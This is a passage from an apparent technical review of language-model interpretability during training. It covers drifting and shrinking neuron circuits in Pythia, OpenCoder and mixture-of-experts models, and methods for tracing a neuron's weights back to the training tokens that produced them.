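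But a connection could also form without that benefit. The German signal is present in nearly every German trigram, so any update that strengthens a phrase detector on its trigram also makes it more sensitive to neuron 669. This alternative doesn't readily explain why the dependence began so long after the model had learned the trigrams. If the interference explanation is right, setting neuron 669 to its German average during English text should make the phrase detectors fire wrongly and raise the loss on English. The alternative doesn't imply this result.

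Whatever its cause, the connection probably changed the training signal that neuron 669 received. Once later neurons use its output, the error signal also passes back through them to neuron 669. Its later updates may therefore have depended more on phrases and less on the frequencies of single words. This is an inference, because Quirke and colleagues measured losses and activations, not gradients.

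### Chosen trigrams

Quirke and colleagues chose the 189 trigrams because the model depended on neuron 669 to predict them. The trigrams are therefore not a random sample of German, and the researchers make no claim about German phrases in general. If the model's dependence on the neuron only drifted up and down during training, it would still appear to have risen for trigrams chosen for high dependence at the end.

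Drift probably doesn't explain the whole trend, because the increase in loss from ablating the neuron also grew on ordinary German text, where no phrases were selected, from 0.4% to over 10%. Both direct and indirect effects contributed to the large later increases. The selection of phrases also doesn't explain why the model could predict the trigrams so early. It does limit what we can conclude from the study about how much of the neuron's role is completing phrases, and the neuron may also belong to other circuits.

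### The overlap with warm-up

Around step 512, the model's predictions improved rapidly on English as well as German, so the German neuron appeared as part of a much broader change. It also appeared during Pythia's linear warm-up, while the learning rate was still rising. The updates up to step 512 added up to about 92 steps at the full rate, and those up to step 1,000 to about 350. Quirke and colleagues acknowledge that much of the apparent suddenness could come from this acceleration.

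Two later experiments suggest that warm-up doesn't determine everything about this period. Belrose and colleagues retrained Pythia 14M and 70M with a warm-up ten times the usual length and found no consistent effect. He and colleagues halved the warm-up in a model of 31 million weights, and the features they tracked in the unembedding peaked at the same checkpoints as with the full warm-up. Neither group looked for German detectors, but the retrained 70M model would be a natural place to look.

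Pythia's checkpoints are too far apart to date the change precisely, with none between steps 512 and 1,000 or between 1,000 and 2,000. The workshop abstract of *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* described the neuron's formation as gradual, while the full paper places most of it in the rapid early change. A run of a larger model, *pythia 160m seed42 dense*, has a checkpoint every 50 steps from step 100 to step 3,000. It started from different weights, so researchers would have to search it for its own German neuron.

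### Which text was responsible

The whole history comes from one training run. It shows what neuron 669 responded to and what depended on it at each stage, but not which tokens changed its weights. In the two-step example with "und" and "and", the English sentence did more than the German one to make the neuron selective. Much of neuron 669's selectivity may likewise have come from English passages on which it fired when it shouldn't have. Quirke and colleagues didn't remove German text, change its frequency or move it to another part of training, so their results can't show whether German or English text contributed more.

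## What happens to neurons after a behaviour has been learned

In Pythia 70M, the German neuron kept gaining influence long after the model had learned the phrases that came to depend on it. For other behaviours too, a model's predictions may stop improving within the first few per cent of training, while the neurons that contribute to them keep changing until the end.

### Subject-verb agreement in Pythia

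*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) follows one behaviour in Pythia 1B and in ten runs of Pythia 410M with different seeds. The models had to choose a verb after phrases such as "The guard near the doctors", where a second noun separates the subject from the verb. Each test item has two sentences, one with a singular subject and one with its plural, and a model passes only if it prefers the correct verb in both.

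Up to step 512, every model passed fewer than 2% of the pairs, because all of them gave singular verbs a higher probability whatever the subject. By step 2,000 of 143,000, the median 410M run passed 96.9% and Pythia 1B passed 99.0%. By the end of training, these figures had fallen slightly, to 91.7% and 94.8%.

To measure which units the behaviour depends on, Yao and colleagues start from the agreement gap G. This is the average of log(p₁/p₂), where p₁ is the probability of the verb that fits the original sentence and p₂ that of the verb that doesn't. For any set of units,

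necessity = (G − G_avg)/G

sufficiency = (G − G_swap)/(G − G_other)

G_avg is the gap after the units are ablated by fixing each one at its average activation. G_swap is the gap when the model processes the original sentence but the units take the activations they have on the sentence with the other subject. G_other is the gap between the same two verbs when the model processes that other sentence, so it is normally negative. A necessity of 100% means that the gap falls to zero when these units are ablated. A sufficiency of 100% means that swapping their activations changes the gap as much as swapping the subject does.

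The researchers then ranked all MLP neurons by their activation at the subject multiplied by the gradient of the gap with respect to that activation, computed in a simplified, locally linear version of the model. They estimated how many of the top-ranked neurons it takes to reach 50% on both measures. They also scored each attention head by the lower of its necessity and sufficiency at the last token before the verb. "L15 H7" means head 7 in layer 15, counting from zero.

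| Step in Pythia 1B | Neurons needed | L15 H7 | L15 H2 | L13 H7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49.4% | 30.7% | at most 3.5% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

The model could already choose the right verb at step 2,000, but it needed hundreds of neurons to do so. By step 18,000, that number had fallen by more than 95%, to 21. Most of the neurons in the smaller group had been in the larger one. All 21 were among the 42 in the set at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still in the final set of 31.

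Most of the 410M runs followed the same pattern. The eight that trained without major disruption needed 345 to 766 neurons at step 2,000. Six of them needed 6 to 29 by the end, while in the other two the number fell to 23 and 24, then rose to 48 and 58.

The remaining two runs had loss spikes, and they show that different neurons can produce the same behaviour. In one run, the number of neurons needed jumped at about step 83,000, although the model's agreement accuracy did not fall. None of the 12 neurons in its set at step 50,000 was in the final set of 30. The other run lost much of its ability to make verbs agree at around step 123,000 and then relearned it. Only one of the 35 neurons in its earlier set was among the final 255.

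Attention heads were less stable than neurons even in undisturbed runs. In Pythia 1B, L13 H7 replaced L15 H7 as the leading head, and six of the ten 410M runs also ended with a different leading head. The new head was in an earlier layer in three of those runs, a later layer in two, and the same layer in one.

Many of the neurons stayed in use, but the attention head that carried their signal changed. The researchers found this by altering a neuron's activation, measuring the effect on the verb, and repeating the test while holding one head at its original value. Any part of the effect that disappeared must have passed through that head. Early in training, the important neurons' signal passed mostly through L15 H7, later through both L15 H7 and L13 H7, and by the end mainly through L13 H7.

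### Eighteen neurons and one head

For the fully trained Pythia 1B, Yao and colleagues built a smaller circuit by hand. It consists of L13 H7 and 18 neurons, ten at the subject and eight at the last token before the verb. This is a different set from the 18 long-lasting neurons mentioned above, which all act at the subject. The ten at the subject fire strongly on plural subjects and respond to singular subjects about as they do to words that aren't nouns, so they detect plurals. Of the other eight, some push the model towards the correct verb and others push it away from that verb.

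The intact model has a gap of 3.48, which makes the correct verb about 32 times as likely as the wrong one on a typical sentence. Ablating the circuit lowers the gap to 0.76, which makes the correct verb about twice as likely, so the circuit's necessity is 78%. Swapping the circuit's activations gives a gap of −2.29, which makes the wrong verb about ten times as likely as the correct one. Since G_other is −3.48, the circuit's sufficiency is 5.77/6.96, or 83%. Testing L13 H7 with every neuron in the relevant layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many neurons as in the circuit, gives a necessity of 83% and a sufficiency of 88%.

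The circuit also works on sentences from Wikipedia, with a necessity of 73% and a sufficiency of 82%, though it fails when an adverb comes just before the verb. It is only part of the mechanism, since L15 H2 still carries some of the signal. The comparison also leaves out the first MLP layer, where ablation damages predictions much more broadly. Yao and colleagues suspect that this layer constructs the information about number, which the circuit then passes on. They chose the candidates partly by judgement, so an equally good circuit could be smaller or contain different neurons.

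### Drift in a code model

Neuroscientists call it representational drift when different brain cells come to carry a piece of information while the animal's behaviour stays the same. In the single-author preprint *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam (2026) looks for the equivalent in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for programming. The study covers 35 checkpoints between 4.2 billion and 2.03 trillion training tokens, all trained at a constant learning rate. The first checkpoint had been trained on about as much text as Pythia at step 2,000.

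Wilam examines 169 Python constructs, such as the `for` loop and the function `len`. For each construct, the study compares every neuron's activation when the token plays its grammatical role with the neuron's activation when the same token appears elsewhere, for example in a comment. The 5% of neurons with the largest difference (7,373 of the model's 147,456) count as the construct's carriers.

A carrier set chosen this way depends partly on the prompts, so Wilam built two versions of every prompt collection. The carrier sets from the two versions overlapped by about 84%, so only turnover above about 16% counts as a change in the model.

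In 16 constructs, the grammar largely determines a later token, such as the colon at the end of a `for` line. The model's loss on these tokens had stopped falling by 84 billion training tokens, 4% of the way through training. Over the rest of training, it stayed flat in 20 of 24 series of measurements and rose in the other four. The model still had more to learn about these constructs, since its loss on later uses of a loop's variable name was still above what a perfect predictor could reach.

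Meanwhile, the model came to depend more on whichever carriers it had at the time. At 4.2 billion tokens, removing them raised the loss by 0.06 more than removing a random set of the same size. This difference grew to 0.25 at 84 billion tokens and 0.40 at the end. These are medians over only 16 constructs, and the 95% interval for the final figure is 0.10 to 0.70.

The set of carrier neurons kept changing. Around 84 billion tokens, turnover over the next 20,000 to 30,000 steps was 40 percentage points above the noise, and it was still 30 points above at the end of training. Only 14% of the carriers from 84 billion tokens were still in the final set. Removing the old set from the final model did 0.14 more damage than removing a random set, but the interval includes zero, so the difference could be due to chance.

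None of the 169 constructs met the study's criterion for settling. Wilam had predicted that most would, and had to correct the criterion after seeing the data because the original version produced false settling dates near the end of the run. The study tested the corrected version by adding artificial settling to the measured curves. The criterion detected over 99% of the abrupt cases, as well as gradual ones up to 500 billion tokens. It missed every gradual case at 1 trillion tokens or later, so slow settling late in training remains possible.

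Neurons often left a construct's set and later came back, rather than being steadily replaced by new ones. Of those that left, 57% returned, compared with 17% of similar neurons that were outside the set at the same time. Half of the absences lasted 10,000 steps or less. Each construct therefore seems to have a fairly lasting pool of neurons that can carry it, and the ones that respond most strongly change over time.

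### A stable core inside a changing set

Yao and colleagues rank neurons by estimated effect on the output and look for the smallest group that controls half of the model's verb preference. Wilam instead ranks neurons by response, so the set includes many that respond to a construct without affecting any prediction about it.

| | Agreement in Pythia 1B | Constructs in OpenCoder-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
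| What puts a neuron in the set | Effect on the choice of verb | Response to the construct |
| Size of the set at the end | 31 of 131,072 (0.02%) | 7,373 of 147,456 (5%) |
| Late turnover | 12 of 41 leave between steps 50,000 and 143,000 | 35 percentage points above noise over 50,000 to 100,000 steps |

A core of 30 neurons would make up just 0.4% of a construct's carriers, so it could stay unchanged throughout training without noticeably lowering the turnover that Wilam measured. Smaller sets kept changing too, but the smallest had 744 neurons and also consisted of the strongest responders.

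However, the agreement neurons weren't completely stable. Between the last two checkpoints in the table, 29% of them dropped out of the set, some because the set became smaller. Yao and colleagues emphasise instead that 29 of the final 31 neurons were already in the earlier set. Both figures can be true because a shrinking set can lose many members while gaining very few.

The best available evidence on whether OpenCoder also has a stable core comes from ablating the old carriers, the neurons that mattered at 84 billion tokens. Removing them at the end of training did less damage than removing the current set, with a median difference of 0.28. If the old carriers had stayed important, the damage should have been almost as large. This is evidence against a stable core that produces most of the behaviour for most constructs, but with 14 constructs and wide intervals, some constructs could still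 have one.

The models also differ in their training data and learning rate schedules. Pythia's learning rate fell during training, which makes late updates smaller, while OpenCoder's stayed constant. To settle the matter, researchers would have to apply both methods of choosing neurons to the same checkpoints.

### Dense models and mixtures of experts

The models described so far are dense, meaning that every token passes through every neuron of each MLP layer. A mixture-of-experts model divides each of these layers into many smaller blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

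Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, compared the two designs on 906 pairs of items from 12 kinds of relation, such as a country and its capital. They scored each neuron by how much adding its output to the residual stream raised the log probability of the correct answer. At each checkpoint, they took the top 1% of neurons and measured their overlap with the next checkpoint's top 1% as the number of shared neurons divided by the number in either set.

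In OLMo-7B, a dense model, the overlap between top neurons at successive checkpoints peaked at 10.2% around step 70,000 and fell to 4.9% by step 600,000. In OLMoE, which uses 8 of its 64 experts per layer for each token, the overlap dipped to 17.1% at step 200,000 and then climbed to 44.2% by step 1.2 million. These figures mean that near the end of training, about 9% of OLMo-7B's top neurons stayed from one checkpoint to the next, compared with about 61% of OLMoE's.

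Removing the current top 1% of neurons reduced how often the answer was among the model's ten most likely tokens by 96% in OLMo, a dense model, and 35% in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Like OpenCoder, OLMo depended heavily on a set of neurons whose membership kept changing. Wang and colleagues conclude that mixture-of-experts training makes stored knowledge more stable and less fragile. But they compared only one model of each kind, and the two were trained on different data, as the researchers acknowledge. They also didn't compare the damage with the effect of removing random neurons.

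The router could explain some of the stability. An expert that it doesn't choose adds nothing to the stream, so if the same experts handle the same facts throughout training, neurons in the other experts can hardly reach the top 1%. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured neurons and experts separately, using text from several domains such as mathematics and medicine. They scored each neuron by the size of its output after router weighting, and each expert by the sum of its neurons' scores.

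Between neighbouring checkpoints of OLMoE, the typical rank correlation was 0.990 for experts and 0.939 for neurons. In OpenMoE, another mixture-of-experts model, the correlations were 0.916 and 0.842. These small changes added up, and the correlation between the first and last checkpoints was only 0.337 for OLMoE's neurons and 0.450 for OpenMoE's. Neurons often changed rank even when the router's choices barely changed, so a fairly stable expert can contain neurons whose ranks keep changing.

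This reorganisation happened mostly during pre-training. In the later stages that turn a pre-trained model into an assistant, neuron rankings had a typical correlation of at least 0.997 between neighbouring checkpoints. The first of those stages, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, changed the rankings more than the stages after it.

### From one language to several

Some of the change has a clear direction. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* follows 200 concepts, such as "earthquake", through the training of BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model. For each concept and language, the researchers found the 500 MLP neurons whose activations best separated sentences containing the concept from other sentences. They used translations of the same sentences, so the sets of neurons can be compared across languages.

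Early in training, different languages had mostly different neurons for the same concept. By the end, two languages shared on average about a sixth of their 500 neurons, whereas two random sets would share only a few. Languages shared the most neurons in the middle layers.

The researchers also set the 500 neurons for a concept to their typical values on sentences containing it, then let the model write freely. At step 10,000, when they set neurons chosen from Spanish sentences about earthquakes, the model mostly wrote about earthquakes in Spanish. At step 400,000, the same procedure mostly produced text about earthquakes in English. By then, the neurons influenced the topic but did not determine the language. The model's general preference for common languages probably did, since setting neurons chosen from Swahili sentences never produced Swahili text.

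The overlap figures don't show how neurons came to be shared between languages. A neuron that responded to the Spanish word may have begun to respond to the English one as well, or a new neuron may have replaced it and detected the concept in both languages. A neuron that detects earthquakes in the finished model may have responded to a narrower range of inputs earlier in training.

Wilam found something similar in Python, where `for` at the start of a line and `for` after an indent are different tokens. The overlap between their carrier sets rose from 44% of the possible maximum at the first checkpoint to 59% at the last, while carrier sets for different constructs mostly came to overlap less. Membership never settled, but some of the changes made the sets less specific to individual tokens and more specific to the role those tokens share.

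### Following features with crosscoders

A feature can persist even if different neurons come to compute it. To follow a feature across training checkpoints, researchers can train a crosscoder, which learns one list of features for all the checkpoints. If they trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each checkpoint, they would have to guess which features correspond across checkpoints.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-training*, applied this method to 32 checkpoints of Pythia 160M and Pythia 6.9B. Let a_t(x) be checkpoint t's activation vector for token x in a middle layer. The crosscoder computes

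f(x) = σ(Σ_t E_t a_t(x) + b)

â_t(x) = D_t f(x) + c_t

The encoder matrices E_t combine the activations of all the checkpoints into one list of feature activations, f, and σ keeps most of the values in f at zero. Each checkpoint has its own decoder matrix D_t, which turns f into an estimate of that checkpoint's activations. Training minimises the error of the estimates plus a penalty that grows with each feature's activation times the length of its decoder vector.

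If a feature doesn't exist yet at a checkpoint, its decoder vector for that checkpoint would only add to the error and the penalty, so training shrinks the vector towards zero. The vector's length across checkpoints therefore shows when the feature appears, strengthens and fades, and its direction shows how the model represents the feature at each one.

Ge and colleagues found two main patterns in how features develop during training. Some features, mostly for specific tokens, were present in the random initial weights, weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then slowly faded. Most of the others started forming at about step 1,000. Features that respond to the previous token appeared between roughly steps 1,000 and 5,000, while features for continuing repeated sequences mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

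Once formed, most features lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. This is nearly as long as they could have lasted, since 11 of the 32 checkpoints come before step 1,000, and a feature that appeared at that step and survived to the end would last for 66%. However, around step 1,000, when Pythia's unembedding also reorganised, most features' directions became almost perpendicular to their old ones, and they continued to rotate slowly afterwards. Any neuron that reads such a feature must change its read vector to keep detecting it.

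The method is biased towards finding some of this persistence. All checkpoints share the same activations f, so the crosscoder can follow a feature only if it fires on much the same text throughout. If that text changed, as with a Spanish concept that became multilingual, the crosscoder might show one feature fading and another appearing.

Wilam cites another crosscoder study, *Crosscoding Through Time* by Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, which reports that features and their causal importance consolidate during pre-training. In Wilam's view, this is compatible with drifting neurons, because a learned feature is not the same as a set of neurons. A linear probe on OpenCoder's activations identified the constructs with a median accuracy of at least 99.8% at all three trained checkpoints tested, even though the neurons carrying them had changed.

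### Possible causes

No experiment has yet isolated what causes neurons to change after the loss has settled. But the proposed causes would have different effects, and the measurements fit some of them better than others.

Gradient noise, the random variation in gradients between batches, can change how much each neuron contributes to a learned behaviour without affecting the behaviour. This is possible because many settings of the weights give the same predictions. In the earlier example of two neurons sharing one error, their contributions q₁² and q₂² only have to add up to 1. An 80–20 split and a 50–50 split have the same loss, so if noise moves the neurons from one split to the other, no gradient moves them back.

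Wilam tested two predictions from a theory of such drift in two-layer networks. The theory predicts slower drift for common inputs, but a construct's frequency had no consistent effect on how fast its carriers changed. The theory also predicts slower drift at a lower learning rate. The carriers did change more slowly in a side run with a falling learning rate, but that run also switched to a different mix of data.

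Unrestricted noise should also keep moving the weights at a steady pace when the learning rate is constant. Wilam measured this in one layer. Early in training, the weights moved 65% as far over 20,000 to 30,000 steps as independent random steps would have taken them. Later, they moved only 30% as far. The best-supported account in the study is that noise moves the model among equivalent arrangements, within limits that tighten as training continues. This would explain why neurons that stop carrying a behaviour often return to it. It doesn't explain what tightens the limits, or why the model comes to depend more on the neurons that currently carry the behaviour.

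**Weight decay.** Noise could spread a behaviour over more neurons as easily as over fewer, so it doesn't explain why the agreement circuit shrank. Weight decay might, because it makes inefficient neurons costly. Suppose that a neuron's contribution is cq², where c is how efficiently it picks up the pattern. With plain gradient descent, remaining error e and decay λ, each step multiplies its strength by

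1 + η(ce − λ)

When e has fallen to λ, a neuron with c = 1 stops growing, but a neuron with c = 0.5 is still shrinking. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.1, the contribution of the neuron with c = 0.5 halves about every 6,900 steps, and that of a neuron with c = 0.9 about every 35,000. Two equally efficient neurons would keep their shares.

Decay could therefore cut a circuit of hundreds of neurons down to the most efficient few over tens of thousands of steps, which is roughly the timescale in Pythia. This calculation is only for a toy case, and Adam would change the rates. Yao and colleagues didn't test any cause, but they hypothesise that the early, diffuse circuit acts as a scaffold for a more specialised one. In OpenCoder, the evidence for decay is weak, since the overall size of the three weight matrices that Wilam measured grew by more than 80% during training. The model's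 developers haven't published its decay setting.

If a neuron that helps with agreement also fires on unrelated text, its output interferes with predictions there. The resulting errors should gradually make the neuron stop firing or change its function, as English text did to the German detector in the two-step example. This could shrink the agreement circuit without improving agreement, because the predictions that improve would be on other text.

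In OpenCoder, the sets for different constructs did separate, and 11,402 of 14,196 pairs shared measurably fewer carriers by the end. But how far a pair separated was almost unrelated to how much the loss fell on its rarer construct. Neurons in many sets also changed less than others, although competition between constructs should have made them change more. Neither result rules out interference, since the benefit of separating could appear on text the study didn't measure. A direct test would be to restore the abandoned neurons' earlier activations and check whether the loss rises on text unrelated to agreement.

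These causes could all be at work at once. Wilam proposes training one model twice on the same data, once with a constant learning rate and once with a falling one. That would separate the effect of the learning rate from the effect of what the model is still learning. Varying the weight decay in the same way would test the calculation above.

### Which neuron, at which step

Asking which data formed "the" neuron for a behaviour assumes that the same neuron kept producing it. For a plural detector in Pythia 1B, this is reasonable from about step 8,000, since most of the final subject neurons belong to a group that had formed by then. Even then, the text that taught the model subject-verb agreement may differ from the text that determined which neurons ended up handling it. The model learned agreement from its first 4 billion tokens, when hundreds of neurons contributed to it. It was trained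 on nearly 300 billion more while the circuit shrank and came to use different attention heads.

The assumption is much less justified for a typical carrier in OpenCoder. Most of the neurons in a construct's final set weren't in the set when the loss on that construct stopped falling. A complete record of the updates to one of them could explain how that neuron came to respond to `for` without explaining how the model learned to predict the colon. If noise moved the role from one neuron to another, the question of which tokens were responsible may have no informative answer. Training on the same text in a different order might have put a different neuron in that role.

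A traceable question therefore has to name the neuron, the property being measured and the interval of training. For example, researchers could ask which tokens made a neuron fire on plural subjects between steps 1,000 and 2,000, or which tokens made the verb choice depend on that neuron between steps 8,000 and 18,000. These two questions may have different answers. Researchers also need to measure the property at several checkpoints within the interval, because the neuron may have lost it and regained it.

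## Adding up a neuron's updates to find the tokens that built it

Gradient descent changes a neuron's weights only by adding updates to them, so a complete record of the updates would show how much each training token added. With plain gradient descent, these contributions add up exactly to the total change in the weights, but they don't show what the neuron would have become without a particular token.

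### The weighted sum

Each token's update moves a neuron's read vector along x, the input at that position. Number the training tokens i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Token i adds k_i x_i to the read vector, where

k_i = −η φ′(z_i)(w·g_i)

and z_i, w and g_i have the values they had when the model processed that token. (With batches, η stands for the learning rate divided by the number of tokens in the batch.) After training, the read vector is

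r = r₀ + Σ_i k_i x_i

The bias gains k_i from each token as well. On new text with input x, the value that goes into the activation function is therefore

r·x + b = (r₀·x + b₀) + Σ_i k_i (x_i·x + 1)

A training token contributes more if it moved the neuron further and if its input was more similar to the new input. The write vector is also a sum, w₀ − η Σ_i a_i g_i.

Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, give the general form of this sum for any linear layer trained by gradient descent. They trace the mathematics to work from 1964 on the perceptron, an early single-layer network. They point out that no term ever leaves the sum, so a network forgets something only when other terms outweigh it. They trained a small network on handwritten digits and then on pictures of clothing, and its accuracy on digits fell from 97% to 45%. It classified one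 "1" as a "3". The image still closely matched the "1"s from training, but it also matched pictures of dresses, which shared an output with the digit 3.

For a neuron inside a transformer, the new text's x comes from the finished model, while each x_i comes from the model as it was at the time of that update. Ge and colleagues found that most feature directions in Pythia turned almost perpendicular to their old ones around step 1,000. The x_i of a German token from step 500 may therefore have little similarity to the x of German text in the finished model. Changes in lower layers can also make a neuron more selective without any update to its own weights. The sum includes this effect in the term r₀·x + b₀ without showing it separately, so that term is not the response the untrained model would have given.

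Below the last layer, g_i also includes errors from later positions. The sum therefore attributes the update to the position where the neuron fired, even if the poor prediction that caused it came several words later.

### Three tokens

We can test this on the earlier example with "und" and "and", where the neuron received a German context at (1, 0) and then an English one at (−1, 0). We now give the stream a third coordinate, which doesn't affect the logits, and add a Dutch context at (0.6, 0, 0.8) whose next token is a comma. The neuron fires on the Dutch text and wrongly favours "und", so the update lowers its response to that context.

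The bias stays fixed at 0.5, so each token contributes k_i(x_i·x). The table splits the neuron's final response to each context into these contributions, rounded.

| Source | k | Response to German | Response to Dutch | Response to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | – | 0.600 | 0.560 | 0.400 |
| German token | 0.184 | 0.184 | 0.110 | −0.184 |
| English token | −0.833 | 0.833 | 0.500 | −0.833 |
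| Dutch token | −0.194 | −0.116 | −0.194 | 0.116 |
| Total | – | 1.501 | 0.977 | −0.501 |

The ReLU sets the negative total for English to zero. More than half of the response to German comes from the English token, whose negative coefficient times a negative similarity gives a positive contribution.

When the neuron is trained again on only the English and Dutch tokens, its response to German falls from 1.501 to 0.797. This drop is almost four times the 0.184 listed for the German token in the table. The write vector's second coordinate ends at −0.152 instead of 0.071, so the neuron now favours "and" after German text. In the full run, the German token had turned the write vector strongly towards "und", so the neuron's activity on English raised the loss enough to cause a large correction. In the sum, this correction counts entirely towards the English token.

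Removing the English token instead lowers the response by 0.863, close to the 0.833 in the table. That token came later, so removing it could change fewer of the remaining updates.

### Why the largest terms can mislead

The same problem arises in real training, because each coefficient k_i depends on weights that all the earlier tokens helped to set. According to *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024), removing a sample changes the weights, and every later step multiplies that change, to a first approximation, by I − ηH, where H contains the second derivatives of that step's loss. The weighted sum leaves out these factors. An early text about quantum computing, for example, loses influence if many similar texts follow it, because they would have taught the model much the same thing. In the three-token example, the later steps enlarged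 the effect instead. Influence functions and related methods are designed to estimate the effect of removing a sample without retraining the model.

Updates also cancel one another, and Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) measured by how much in a small classifier of news articles in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*. They added up the sizes of the updates from individual examples and divided the total by the distance the weights actually moved between checkpoints. The ratio was about 1,900 for the word embeddings and 3,100 for the third layer. It was about 16,800 for the biases, because nearly every example changes the biases regardless of its content. Later layers had higher ratios than early ones, which Yeh and colleagues attribute to different examples sharing the same activations there.

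With so much cancellation, a token can have one of the largest terms in the sum even if other tokens' updates undid its entire effect. Totals for groups of tokens, such as all German text or all English text, are probably more informative than a ranking of single tokens because they include the cancellation within each group.

Irie and colleagues found some support for grouping in their image experiments, although they used only the similarities x_i·x, without the error signals. The training images most similar to a test image often came from the wrong class. When they added up the last layer's similarities for each class, the class with the highest total matched the network's answer in 85% of the cases the network got right and 60% of those it got wrong.

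They also recorded the inputs to a small recurrent language model during training on about two million words of Wikipedia. Their test sentence, about a warship, began "Her principal role". The training inputs most similar to the one at "principal" came from "main", "secondary" and "primary", each just after "Her" in a sentence about another warship. A sentence about the singer Nina Simone with "Her first hit song" was not among the matches. The matches are sensible, but similarity doesn't indicate whether a training token raised or lowered a unit's response, which depends on the sign of k_i.

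### What Adam and weight decay change

Language models train with Adam and weight decay, so their updates don't simply add up. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, show that the weights become a moving average of past updates. At a constant learning rate, the read vector after T steps is

r = (1 − ηλ)^T r₀ − η Σ_t (1 − ηλ)^(T−t) m̂_t/(√ŝ_t + ε)

where t now counts training steps. Every contribution shrinks by a fraction ηλ per step. A decay of 0.1 is typical for language models, according to Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*. With a learning rate of 0.0003, a contribution loses 0.003% per step and halves in about 23,000 steps.

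In a run of 143,000 steps, like Pythia's, an update from the first thousand steps would keep only about 1.4% of its size by the end. The last 23,000 steps would account for about half of the total weight in the sum. If a neuron began to detect German at step 512 and still did at the end, its final weights would come almost entirely from later text, which replaced what decay removed. The early tokens might still be the reason later German text strengthened this neuron rather than another, so the sum can identify the text that maintained a neuron but miss the text that started it.

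A falling learning rate makes the contributions more even. Bergsma and colleagues give the coefficient of update i at step t as

α_i Π_{j=i+1}^{t} (1 − α_j), with α_j = η_j λ

If the learning rate falls in a straight line from 0.0003 to zero over 143,000 steps, the updates from just past the midpoint count most. The first updates count about 40% as much, and the starting weights keep 12% of their size. Bergsma and colleagues acknowledge that this view leaves out how each update depends on earlier weights, which is also why the three-token table differed from the rerun.

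Adam also makes it harder to divide one step among its tokens. It rescales each coordinate of the read vector separately, so a token's similarity to a new input becomes a weighted similarity, with more weight on coordinates whose recent gradients were small. A researcher who records ŝ can still split each step exactly among current and earlier tokens, as Rofin and colleagues did with their three gradient components, but each token's share depends on the other tokens through ŝ.

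### A sum from the finished weights alone

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derive a similar sum without any record of training. They assume that training has reached a stationary point, where the average gradient of the loss, including a weight decay penalty of (λ/2)‖W‖², is zero. Let W be a weight matrix, h_i its input for training example i, ℓ_i the loss on that example, and n the number of examples. The theorem is

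WᵀW = −(1/nλ) Σ_i (∇_h ℓ_i) h_iᵀ

The left side describes which input directions the layer amplifies. The proof takes two lines:

λW + (1/n) Σ_i (∇_{Wh} ℓ_i) h_iᵀ = 0

λWᵀW + (1/n) Σ_i (∇_h ℓ_i) h_iᵀ = 0

The first line is the stationarity condition. Multiplying it by Wᵀ gives the second line, because Wᵀ maps the gradient at the layer's output to the gradient at its input.

For a single neuron's read vector, the first line already gives

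r = −(1/nλ) Σ_i φ′(z_i)(w·g_i) x_i

This sum resembles the one over training updates, but it uses only quantities from the finished model and does not include the starting weights or the order of the data. Yeh and colleagues describe an older method, representer point selection, that uses a sum of this kind for a network's last layer.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues tested the theorem on image classifiers with five hidden layers of ReLU neurons, trained on handwritten digits and on small colour photographs until they fitted the training data almost perfectly. By then the two sides of the equation were highly correlated in every layer. On the photographs, however, the correlation was low for most of training and rose sharply only near the end. The weight decay may explain why, because any remaining average gradient G makes the formula for r wrong by G/λ, which is 10,000 times G with their decay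 λ of 0.0001.

A language model may not come close to such a point. Most are trained on each text only once and stop while the loss is still falling. The weights settle at the end mainly because the learning rate has dropped, and lowering the learning rate doesn't change the gradient. Even if the weights stopped changing under AdamW, they would satisfy a different equation, because AdamW balances decay against the rescaled gradient. The theorem also can't recover a neuron's history, because runs that end with different neurons can each satisfy it with their own weights.

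The theorem is an alternative to an earlier conjecture, the neural feature ansatz. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2022) proposed that WᵀW is proportional to the average of ∇f ∇fᵀ, where ∇f is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the layer's input. Later versions raise the average to some power. A layer should therefore amplify the directions that most affect the output. Across 121 classification tasks, the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85.

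The ansatz can fail, though. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) proves it for deep linear networks but gives a counterexample with two ReLU neurons, for which no power works. Boix-Adsera and colleagues built a case in which their formula matched the trained weights with a cosine similarity of 0.994, while the ansatz stayed below 0.068. The ansatz is also less useful for tracing tokens because it contains no prediction errors. Each input's term measures how sensitive the output is at that input, not how the input changed the weights.

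### A neuron tied to "war"

In one early experiment, researchers trained a three-layer language model on Wikipedia text with plain stochastic gradient descent. They recorded how much each passage changed each weight, because attributing changes to whole batches of 20 passages had proved too noisy. At each step they kept only the 1,000 largest changes, covering about 0.13% of the weights outside the embeddings, and looked for words that were unusually common in the passages that caused them.

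For unit 96 in the last layer, these words included "war", "church" and "storm". The experimenters then set the unit to zero. The model predicted "war" before or after this ablation in 232 places, and its prediction changed in 56% of them. In the examples they give, the model predicted "war" only after the ablation. The unit therefore seems to have suppressed "war" where the word didn't belong. This fits the update rule, since wrongly predicting "war" pushes a write vector away from that word.

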